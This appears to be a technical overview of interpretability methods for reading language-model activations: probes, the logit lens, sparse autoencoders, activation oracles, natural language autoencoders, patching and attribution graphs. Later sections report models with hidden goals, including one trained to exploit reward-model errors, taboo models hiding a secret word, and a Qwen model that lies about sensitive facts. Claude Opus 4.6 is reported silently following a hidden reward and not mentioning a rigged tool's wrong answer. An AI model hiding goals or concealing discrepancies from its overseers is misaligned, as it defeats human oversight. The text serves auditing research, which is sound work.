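Perturbations can also mislead when they push a variable outside its normal range. A variable could have no effect on the mouth over that whole range and still produce a grin when pushed far enough. For an autoencoder, p(z) shows which values are normal, but activations have no equivalent guide. Taken literally, the published formula for the early object edits adds a feature at 4,000 times the length of the entire sparse code at that position, while in normal use no single feature can exceed that length. The edits still put objects in the right place, so they show that the direction can control layout under these conditions, but they are much weaker evidence of what the feature does at its usual strength.

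## Reading what a language model's activations encode

Researchers study what a language model's activations encode by building readers, which take an activation and return a label, a list of tokens or a description in words. For example, if a prompt mentions a war that ended in 1918 and the model dates the treaty to 1919, a reader can be used to look for the year 1918 in the activations. Every reader also contributes information from another source, such as its trained weights or general knowledge. Its output may come from that source instead of the activation, or may only repeat the prompt, so each method needs a control that rules out both possibilities.

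### Probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders

A probe takes the activation h from one layer and position and returns the probability of a property, such as whether the text mentions a year before 1920. A linear probe computes

p(property | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

To train and test a probe, an experimenter collects activations from texts with known labels, fits its parameters w and b to some of them, and measures accuracy on the rest. A probe can therefore find only properties that someone has labeled.

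A flexible probe can also learn a task that has nothing to do with what the network computes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word a random label and training the probe to predict it, which it can do only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call the difference in accuracy between the real task and the random labels the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its success could come from memorising words. In their experiments, probes with a hidden layer were about as accurate on parts of speech as linear ones but much less selective.

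The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, needs no training. It applies the model's own last step to the activation h_l after layer l:

p_l(w) = softmax(U · norm(h_l))_w

U is the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before U. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. At the last layer these are the model's actual predictions, so they can be used to check the method, but earlier layers may not use the same format. This method produced nothing recognisable from the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B. A variant called the tuned lens first passes h_l through a linear map and offset trained to match the final prediction. It recovers more from early layers, but some of the prediction may come from the trained map rather than from h_l.

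A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes a strength a_j ≥ 0 for each of m features and rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Σ_j a_j d_j plus a constant vector, where d_j is the learned direction of feature j. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, give a common training objective, which for n activations is

L = (1/n) Σ_i [ ‖h⁽ⁱ⁾ − ĥ⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ Σ_j |a_j⁽ⁱ⁾| ]

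The second term pushes most strengths to zero and shrinks the rest, and a larger λ leaves fewer active features. For example, if a single feature of unit length has a true strength of 5, the value of a that minimises (5 − a)² + λa is 5 − λ/2. As with image generators, people or language models then name the numbered features from the examples that activate them most.

Those names can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, in a paper first called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models on reconstruction and automated interpretability tests. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so an SAE can find a direction that is active on "horse" even though the network has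 learned nothing about horses. In the revised version, they conclude that high average scores don't establish that an SAE has found learned features, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. They also recommend measuring how abstract the features are. This makes sense because a feature that responds to many different words for one idea is harder to explain by the input alone.

### Asking a language model to describe an activation

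A verbalizer returns sentences instead of labels or numbered features. In Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), an experimenter runs the target model on a text and saves the activation at one token, for example "Louvre". They then run a second prompt, such as "The name of the city where x is located is", and replace the activation at x with the saved one. If the model continues with "Paris", the activation carried at least enough information to identify the Louvre. Patchscopes requires no training if the same model processes both the text and the second prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the logit lens is a special case of Patchscopes.

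Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced LatentQA, a task and dataset for training the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. An instruction in the conversation determines the answers, so the researchers know them. For example, if a user has asked the assistant to build a paradox out of quantum mechanics, one question might be how the assistant will engage the user. Training maximises log p(answer | question, h). Their method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), inserts the activations from every position of the text, while Patchscopes inserts the activation from only one.

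Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks. Anthropic's companion post of the same name describes seven yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a text expresses a positive sentiment. It also describes a task in which the verbalizer predicts the text before or after the token that the activation came from. This task needs no labels, which makes large-scale training possible, but it also rewards the verbalizer for recovering text. Karvonen and colleagues report that their verbalizers matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on benchmarks for auditing models.

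### Does the verbalizer reveal more than the prompt?

Suppose the target processes a text about the United States and a verbalizer correctly answers that the currency is the dollar. The activation may have contained "dollar", or it may have contained only "United States", with the verbalizer supplying the currency from its own training. The answer would reveal what the target had worked out only in the first case. Li and colleagues call information privileged if one can get it from the model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

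They tested LIT and Patchscopes on six kinds of facts from earlier evaluations, including currencies, athletes' sports and the companies that make products. As a baseline, they gave the same model the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers for two models with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | What the answering model receives | Llama 3 | Ministral |
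|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations from all positions | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation from one position | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text-only baseline | The text itself | 0.64 | 0.68 |

For Llama 3, LIT and the baseline had equal averages, but LIT did significantly better on athletes' sports and positions and significantly worse on the countries that foods come from. Passing this test is poor evidence that a verbalizer has found privileged information, because a model can do this well without activations.

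The researchers then tested whether the activations contain enough of the prompt for a verbalizer to answer questions using only text recovered from them. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild the text from layer-15 activations. An ordinary Llama 3 then answered the questions from the rebuilt text, averaging 0.64 across the six tasks, the same as LIT. When the text is rebuilt from only one activation, the best version averages about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes, which gets credit if any of its many outputs contains the answer. LIT could therefore reach its score by recovering the prompt, but the test doesn't show that it works this way.

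To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people whom the verbalizer had never encountered. The target learned each person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the attributes matched what the names suggested, 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes between people before training the target, and 0% when the attributes were invented too. When the verbalizer was given activations from the target trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

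These failures are less damaging because it is unclear whether the activations contained the facts. In a version with 200 people and at most ten values per attribute, a linear probe was right only about a quarter of the time, while guessing would be right at least a tenth of the time. A target model can learn a fact about a person without that fact being easy to read from its activations whenever the person's name appears.

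The reverse experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained only the verbalizer on the invented people, so the target's activations could not contain the facts. Averaged over the six attributes, Patchscopes was still right 37% of the time and LIT 27%. When both models had learned the facts, the averages were 35% and 24%. Since the verbalizers did just as well when the target had not learned the facts, their answers when both models had learned them probably also came mostly from their own training.

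Activation oracles have similar problems. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public oracles for Qwen3, a Chinese family of language models, often give answers too vague to be wrong and invent details when questioned further. It attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle paraphrases text recovered from the activation. A longer version, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, also identifies shared knowledge as a confound. The researchers asked about politically sensitive facts that a Qwen model lies about, but the oracle was itself a retrained Qwen that had learned the same facts, and it gave answers more readily without activations than with them.

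Some results favour the oracles. In predicting nearby tokens in a target model's reasoning, the oracle scored 0.38 for the next tokens and 0.45 for the previous ones, where 1 is perfect. A language model given only the tokens that the activations came from scored 0.30 and 0.20. The activations added information, but mostly about preceding text, which a reader with the transcript already has. In the same experiments, the oracle predicted whether the target was about to answer A or B with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

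*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data modestly reduces vagueness and invented details. It uses text that the target itself generated, along with questions that an oracle can't answer through text inversion. But more training on a topic can backfire. According to *When activation oracles learn not to read*, oracles retrained on a concept stopped naming it when reading activations, although a linear decoder could still find it inside the oracle. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

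### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA and activation oracles need training questions with known answers, but nobody knows the full contents of an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for known answers by scoring a description on whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

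A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks that begin as copies of the target. The verbalizer AV receives one activation h in place of a token's vector and writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor AR contains only the target's layers up to the one under study. It reads z, without access to h or the prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its last activation into an estimate of h. Both networks train to minimise

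L = E_h E_{z ∼ AV(·|h)} ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where the averages run over activations from a large collection of text and over the explanations that the verbalizer might write. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1.

Training failed when it started from plain copies of the target, because the verbalizer had never received an activation as input and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore used a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read snippets of text and described what a model would need to consider to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from the activations at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions.

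The next stage trains both networks on reconstruction. The reconstructor's part is ordinary regression, but the error can't pass backwards through a text made of separately sampled words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and each receives the reward

r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

If three explanations lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. In practice, training uses the logarithm of the error and adds a penalty for moving too far from the warm start, which helps keep the explanations readable.

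They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E_h ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always answering with the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Suppose that half of all activations are (1, 0), from texts about horses, and half are (0, 1), from texts about ships. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the verbalizer writes "horse" or "ship" and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

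The warm start usually reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, an informal outside test, measured 0.712 for their public models on text held out from training. Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. A trained NLA also writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so researchers usually run it only on selected parts of a long conversation.

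### Checks on the explanations

Since reconstruction doesn't directly reward true explanations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests with known answers. Some tests covered user traits that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. They trained NLAs on three Claude models, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Performance on the tests generally improved as the FVE rose, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on classification for Opus 4.6.

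The researchers concede that a language model given the full text would probably score high on all five tests. They use the tests to compare NLAs with each other, not to show that an NLA provides information that reading the prompt does not. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in the evaluations of older verbalizers.

The two networks could also develop a private code, for example one in which the order of the paragraphs carries information that a human reader would miss. The researchers tested for this by rewriting the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing, shuffling the points and translating into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. Summarising the explanations or removing contradictions lowered it much more, but these changes also remove content. The paraphrase results are good evidence that the reconstructor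 relies on the meaning of the words.

The explanations also agreed well with SAE features active on the same activations. An SAE can't use knowledge about the world to fill gaps, so this agreement makes it less likely that the verbalizer purely invented its explanations. But the explanations are often more specific than the features, which makes agreement hard to measure, and the two agree most easily on topics that are obvious from the prompt. The researchers changed what a model wrote by editing an explanation and steering with the edited version, which is evidence about what causes the model's output rather than what its activations encode.

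### False claims about the prompt

NLA explanations often contain false claims about the text that the model has just processed. For a prompt about Korean historical records, one explanation correctly identified the topic but wrongly claimed that the text mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) found that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details such as quotations.

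Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for judging individual claims. In practice, they read explanations for recurring themes and try to confirm anything important by another method. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the same kind of error could affect claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check against the text.

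Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward from a second language model, which scored each explanation against the text and several continuations that the target might write. When this reward applied throughout training, the explanations contained fewer false claims, but mainly because they became vague and hedged. Applying it only for 50 steps at the end made the checkable claims much more accurate, with little increase in vagueness. The scoring excludes claims that nobody can check, including those about the model's inner state, so the improvement doesn't show that these claims, which an auditor would care about most, became more accurate.

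### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

In the example with horses and ships, the verbalizer could learn to write "ship" for texts about horses and "horse" for texts about ships. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, the FVE would still be 0.84. More generally, let π be any one-to-one exchange of texts, and replace the two networks with

AV′(h) = π(AV(h)), AR′(z) = AR(π⁻¹(z))

Then AR′(AV′(h)) = AR(AV(h)), so the loss does not change. The paraphrase tests might not reveal the swap either, because a reconstructor that maps the idea of a ship to the horse activation could also do so when the explanation is in French.

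Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a text can pass this test while describing the activation wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence from Chalnev's version of the method. His explanations were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges faithfulness one claim at a time, asking whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it.

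The swap is possible in principle, but the warm start and the penalty for moving away from it make it less likely. The reconstructor also starts as a network that already processes English, so the word "horse" starts out closer to the right activation than "ship" does. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much protection this gives on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers had Claude write honest guesses for one NLA's warm start and told it to make every statement false for another's. They then counted how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text.

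| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false warm start barely reduced reconstruction quality. Even when the warm start used honest guesses, the share of true claims fell during training while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant on the larger Claude models, so the decline may depend on model size or the amount of training data.

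Other biases in the warm start did disappear. When the researchers had Claude end every description with a call to destroy Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. A fixed sentence contains no information about the activation and takes up limited space. A false claim that varies with the text can still help the reconstructor, so training creates less pressure to remove it.

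Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly in the false descriptions, which may account for most of the result. An NLA trained to describe only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. In a related experiment on Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, and it reached 0.64. Much of the variance in these activations therefore depends on the last few words. An unstated plan or suspicion might account for only a small part of the rest, so an explanation could omit it or get it wrong with little effect on the FVE.

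Bazzani and Mossing found signs of this during training. All their measures improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at showing how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when a passage of prose was written.

### Information that the prompt does not contain

Reconstruction answers part of the objection that Li and colleagues raised. A verbalizer that ignored the activation and wrote only from its own knowledge could do no better than an FVE of 0, so a score of 0.7 requires the text to carry information from the activation. But a language model computes the activation h from the prompt, so a reconstructor built from the target's own layers could rebuild h very accurately if the explanation repeated the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an explanation of under 500 tokens can't repeat the longer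 texts in their training data. However, they find that explanations sometimes copy whole sentences, and the experiment with 12 tokens shows that even a short quotation can help reconstruction considerably.

A better test uses information that neither the prompt nor the verbalizer contains. "Taboo" models are trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs trained on four ordinary models to versions of those models retrained to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Some of these positions may follow hints from which any reader could guess the word. Bazzani and Mossing instead read the activation at the first token of the model's reply, before it has written any hints. Their explanations contained the secret word far more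 often there than anywhere else.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the NLA the difference between each taboo model's activations and those of its original, h_taboo − h_original. The subtraction removes much of what both models compute from the same text. The explanations revealed the secret word for most of the taboo models. These experiments are the best evidence that NLAs can convey privileged information, but they are fairly easy cases, because the secret is a single common word that training has made important in almost every conversation. A fact about one invented person, as in the tests by Li and colleagues, is probably much harder to read.

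NLAs have also helped with a more realistic task. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the model that scored its answers. An automated investigator without access to the training data found the goal in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% with other tools. But the NLA's two networks began as copies of the altered Haiku, so the verbalizer's weights also contained information about the scoring errors. Its explanations may have come partly from those weights rather than from the activations, as with the invented people. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an unaltered Haiku would test this.

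What counts as privileged information also depends on who is reading the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age of a blog's author, the period of a piece of prose and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the questions, Qwen did better with NLA explanations of its own activations than with the text itself, so the explanations brought out information that prompting it did not. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better with the text alone than Qwen did with either. An auditor with access to a stronger model might therefore learn more about these authors by giving it the text than by reading the explanations. Another Claude model had written the descriptions for the warm start, which may have taught the verbalizer to mention things that Qwen would normally leave out.

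Knowing what an activation contains may also do little to explain an output. In another experiment, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. If Qwen chose the marked answer but got the question right without the mark, the mark had caused the error. In its other errors, Qwen gave the same wrong answer with or without the mark. A judge used the NLA's explanation at the last square to try to tell the two kinds of error apart. Neither more training after the first 100 steps nor an improved NLA made the judge noticeably better at this.

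Bazzani and Mossing cite a similar result from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026). Several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. One possible reason is that an activation records what the network computed from the prompt it was given, and may contain little about what it would have computed from a different one.

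## Testing whether a representation caused the output

An activation can contain information that the network never uses. Consider a toy model that receives two numbers, s and t, and keeps both in its state:

h = (s, t), x = 3s

A probe that returns the second coordinate recovers t on every input. But adding 10 to t during a run leaves the output x unchanged, while adding 1 to s raises x by 3. The state encodes both numbers, but the model uses only s to compute x.

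If t equals s in all the data, a probe could predict the output from t without error. Only a run in which s and t differ would show that t has no effect. Later layers may never use the property that a probe decodes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, lists this among the main problems with probes.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features and ranked the features both by how closely they matched the direction of an existing probe for whether a statement is true and by how much they affected the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

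Removing a decodable direction can have the opposite of the expected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a 160-million-parameter model at a point in training when it did worse than chance at choosing between two names. One possible cause was a direction in its activations that distinguished repeated names from new ones. Subtracting this direction should have reduced the errors if it had caused them, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290 when the researchers subtracted it once, and to 0.230 when they subtracted four times as much.

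### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes part of a representation. An experimenter runs the model up to a chosen layer and position, deletes the part in question, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the output with that of a normal run. To remove a direction d of length 1 from an activation h, one computes

h′ = h − (h · d) d

which sets the component along d to zero. Zero may itself be an unusual value, so researchers often substitute the average over many texts instead. Elazar and colleagues combined ablation with probing in 2021. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes, they used a probe to find the direction of a property, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

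Ablating an SAE feature has an added complication, because the SAE doesn't rebuild the activation exactly. Substituting the SAE's output would change the activation in ways that have nothing to do with the feature. Gu and colleagues therefore keep the original activation and add only the change due to feature k:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) a_k d_k

Here a_k is the feature's strength and d_k its direction. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and a value above 1 amplifies it.

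Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. An earlier example asked how a model dates a treaty after reading "The war ended in 1918. The treaty came a year later". To find out whether the model has worked out the year by the word "later", an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Run the prompt with 1918 (the clean run) and save the activations.
2. Run the same prompt with 1931 in place of 1918 (the corrupted run) and record the output.
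3. Run the 1931 prompt again, but replace the activation at "later" in one layer with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves from 1932 towards 1919.

If patching a late layer's activation at the word "later" produces 1919, that activation carried enough information about the date to change the answer. Finding out whether it carried the year 1918 or the finished answer 1919 would require another test, such as moving the activation into a prompt that says "two years later".

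Steering adds a vector d to an activation h during generation, giving h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts, such as polite and rude ones. As with the edits to image generators, a successful change in the output shows what the direction can do at that strength, but doesn't establish what it does in normal runs.

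### Reading a patching score

Researchers usually report a patch's effect as a fraction of the difference between the two runs:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the measured quantity is the score of 1919 minus the score of 1932. It is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run, and 2.5 after the patch at "later". The effect is (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75.

Restoring this one activation therefore moved the score difference three quarters of the way back to its clean value. The effects of different activations need not add up to 1. The next layer at the same position might also score 0.75, because the same information passes through both layers. So the score doesn't show that the activation holds 75% of the information about the date, or that the other 25% lies elsewhere. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which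 uses a version of this formula, notes that results can also fall below 0 or above 1.

The result also depends on the quantity measured. If 1919 and 1932 were the only possible answers, the softmax function would turn the score differences into these probabilities:

| Measure | Corrupted | Patched | Clean | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 1919 minus score of 1932 | −2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
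| Probability of 1919 | 0.119 | 0.924 | 0.982 | 0.93 |
| Is 1919 the preferred answer? (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zhang and Nanda found such differences when they looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), they used a ratio to measure how strongly the effects concentrated on the last token of the fact's subject. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping in another subject, the ratio was 4.33 with probabilities and 1.22 with score differences. When they added random noise to the subject instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. The apparent location of a fact therefore depends partly on the measure and the corruption. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) generally recommends continuous measures such as the score difference, especially for exploring a network, because they also register components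 that contribute without changing the answer. Accuracy can be suitable for confirming a hypothesis.

Patching also can't detect information that is the same in both prompts. Both versions of the treaty prompt call for a year, so patching an activation that makes the model answer with a year could have an effect of 0 even though the answer depends on that activation.

### Attribution graphs

A patching experiment tests one part of the network at a time, while an attribution graph traces chains of internal features from the prompt to one output. The graph combines the two kinds of explanation because it explains the output by what the representations contain and how later steps use them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a graph.

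They first train a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts the output of a feed-forward block from the block's input, so its features can take the place of the block's computation. Each feature reads the residual stream x^ℓ at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of the blocks at that layer and all later ones:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

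JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ^ℓ and the true block output y^ℓ, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Replacing all the feed-forward blocks with these predictions gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.

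Since half of the predictions still differ, they build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. It takes the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original run and adds an error term y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ at every layer and position, so its output on that prompt matches the original exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder misses. If a block outputs 10 and the features predict 7, the error term adds 3. If an intervention then changes the true output to 4 and the prediction to 6, the error term still adds 3, so the local replacement model gives 9 instead of 4.

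With the attention weights fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the strength of feature s and w_{s→t} is the total weight of the direct paths between them. The graph contains nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a chain that leads back to one ends without an explanation. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, but hundreds of nodes often remain.

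In one example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contained paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for the first letters of these words to features that promote "DAG". The word "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on the attention weights. The method doesn't explain these weights, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the attention heads moved it.

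Later work has tested how much of the computation the features capture. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open implementation for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, reports replacement scores of about 0.8, so roughly a fifth of the influence on the output passes through error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that the replacement model should explain the behaviour on its own, so it compares the predictions of the whole replacement with those of the original. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same kind of test to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. It replaces 32 feed-forward blocks at once, without error terms, and generates complete pictures from 512 prompts. The test is demanding because mistakes can build up across blocks and denoising steps.

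A replacement model can produce the right outputs through the wrong mechanism. Suppose a network computes B from A and then C from B. A cross-layer feature for A can write directly to the layer where C appears, so the graph may show A leading straight to C. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose computation the researchers knew. Common sparsity penalties can encourage the shortcut, and the paper gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

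Intervening on the original model can expose such an error. If B is a necessary step, suppressing it should prevent C, while a graph without B predicts no change. Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graphs' predictions. They report broad qualitative agreement, with some deviations.

### A rhyme, a reward and a rigged tool

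Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering and attribution graphs to check the descriptions that their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produced of activations in Claude Opus 4.6. An NLA can rebuild an activation from its description, so an experimenter can edit the description to get a steering vector.

One case concerned the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had discovered in 2025, in the companion study to *Circuit Tracing*, that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it begins the second line. The NLA's description of Opus 4.6 at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then rebuilt activations from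 the original and edited texts, took the difference Δ, and added it at the line break:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

At α = 0.5 and above, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 50%, with some odd results such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit is good evidence that the activation at the line break can influence how the next line ends. It is weaker evidence that the model plans rhymes, since "mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The researchers raise the possibility that the vector made the words "mouse" and "house" more likely in general. Adding the same vector to unrelated text would help test this.

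They also replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5 when they used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The replacement may therefore have failed on Opus because the layer was wrong, the plan was spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction was inaccurate.

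The reward experiment avoids the problem of promoting a particular word. The user asked for a random odd integer, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 always gave odd numbers without the formula and almost always gave even ones with it, and it never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula and steered the model with the resulting vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

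This supports the claim that the activation carried information about the reward and that later steps used it. However, the model also gives odd numbers when there is no reward, so the edit may have erased the information instead of reversing it. An edit that only deleted every mention of the reward would help distinguish these explanations. The behaviour also changes with small details of the prompt and the numerical computation, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

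In the tool experiment, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then used that result.

An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model processed the question, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. The NLA also produced references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret them as a reaction to the discrepancy rather than a plan to deceive.

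The graph doesn't depend on the verbalizer, but it estimates causal effects from gradients. Suppressing the "ends with 91" features and checking whether the answer changes to 492 would test the explanation more directly.

### When other components compensate

An ablation can have no effect even when the component it removes produced the output. Suppose component A normally adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and component B adds 3 only when A contributes nothing. Removing A then leaves the score unchanged, because B adds the 3 instead.

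Wang and colleagues found this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small in 2022. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" using attention heads that copy the right name. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads took over some of the copying.

An experimenter can respond by removing both components, or by removing A while holding B at its value from the normal run. In the example, either intervention lowers the score by 3. It is hard to know which components to test together, as it is with prompt sentences that can replace each other. An ablation without an effect therefore shows that the network can produce the same output without the component, but the component may still have contributed in the normal run.

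### States the network never enters

Interventions can also produce effects through routes that the network doesn't normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small example. A network puts an input in class A if the sum of three units is positive. One of these units computes

u = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

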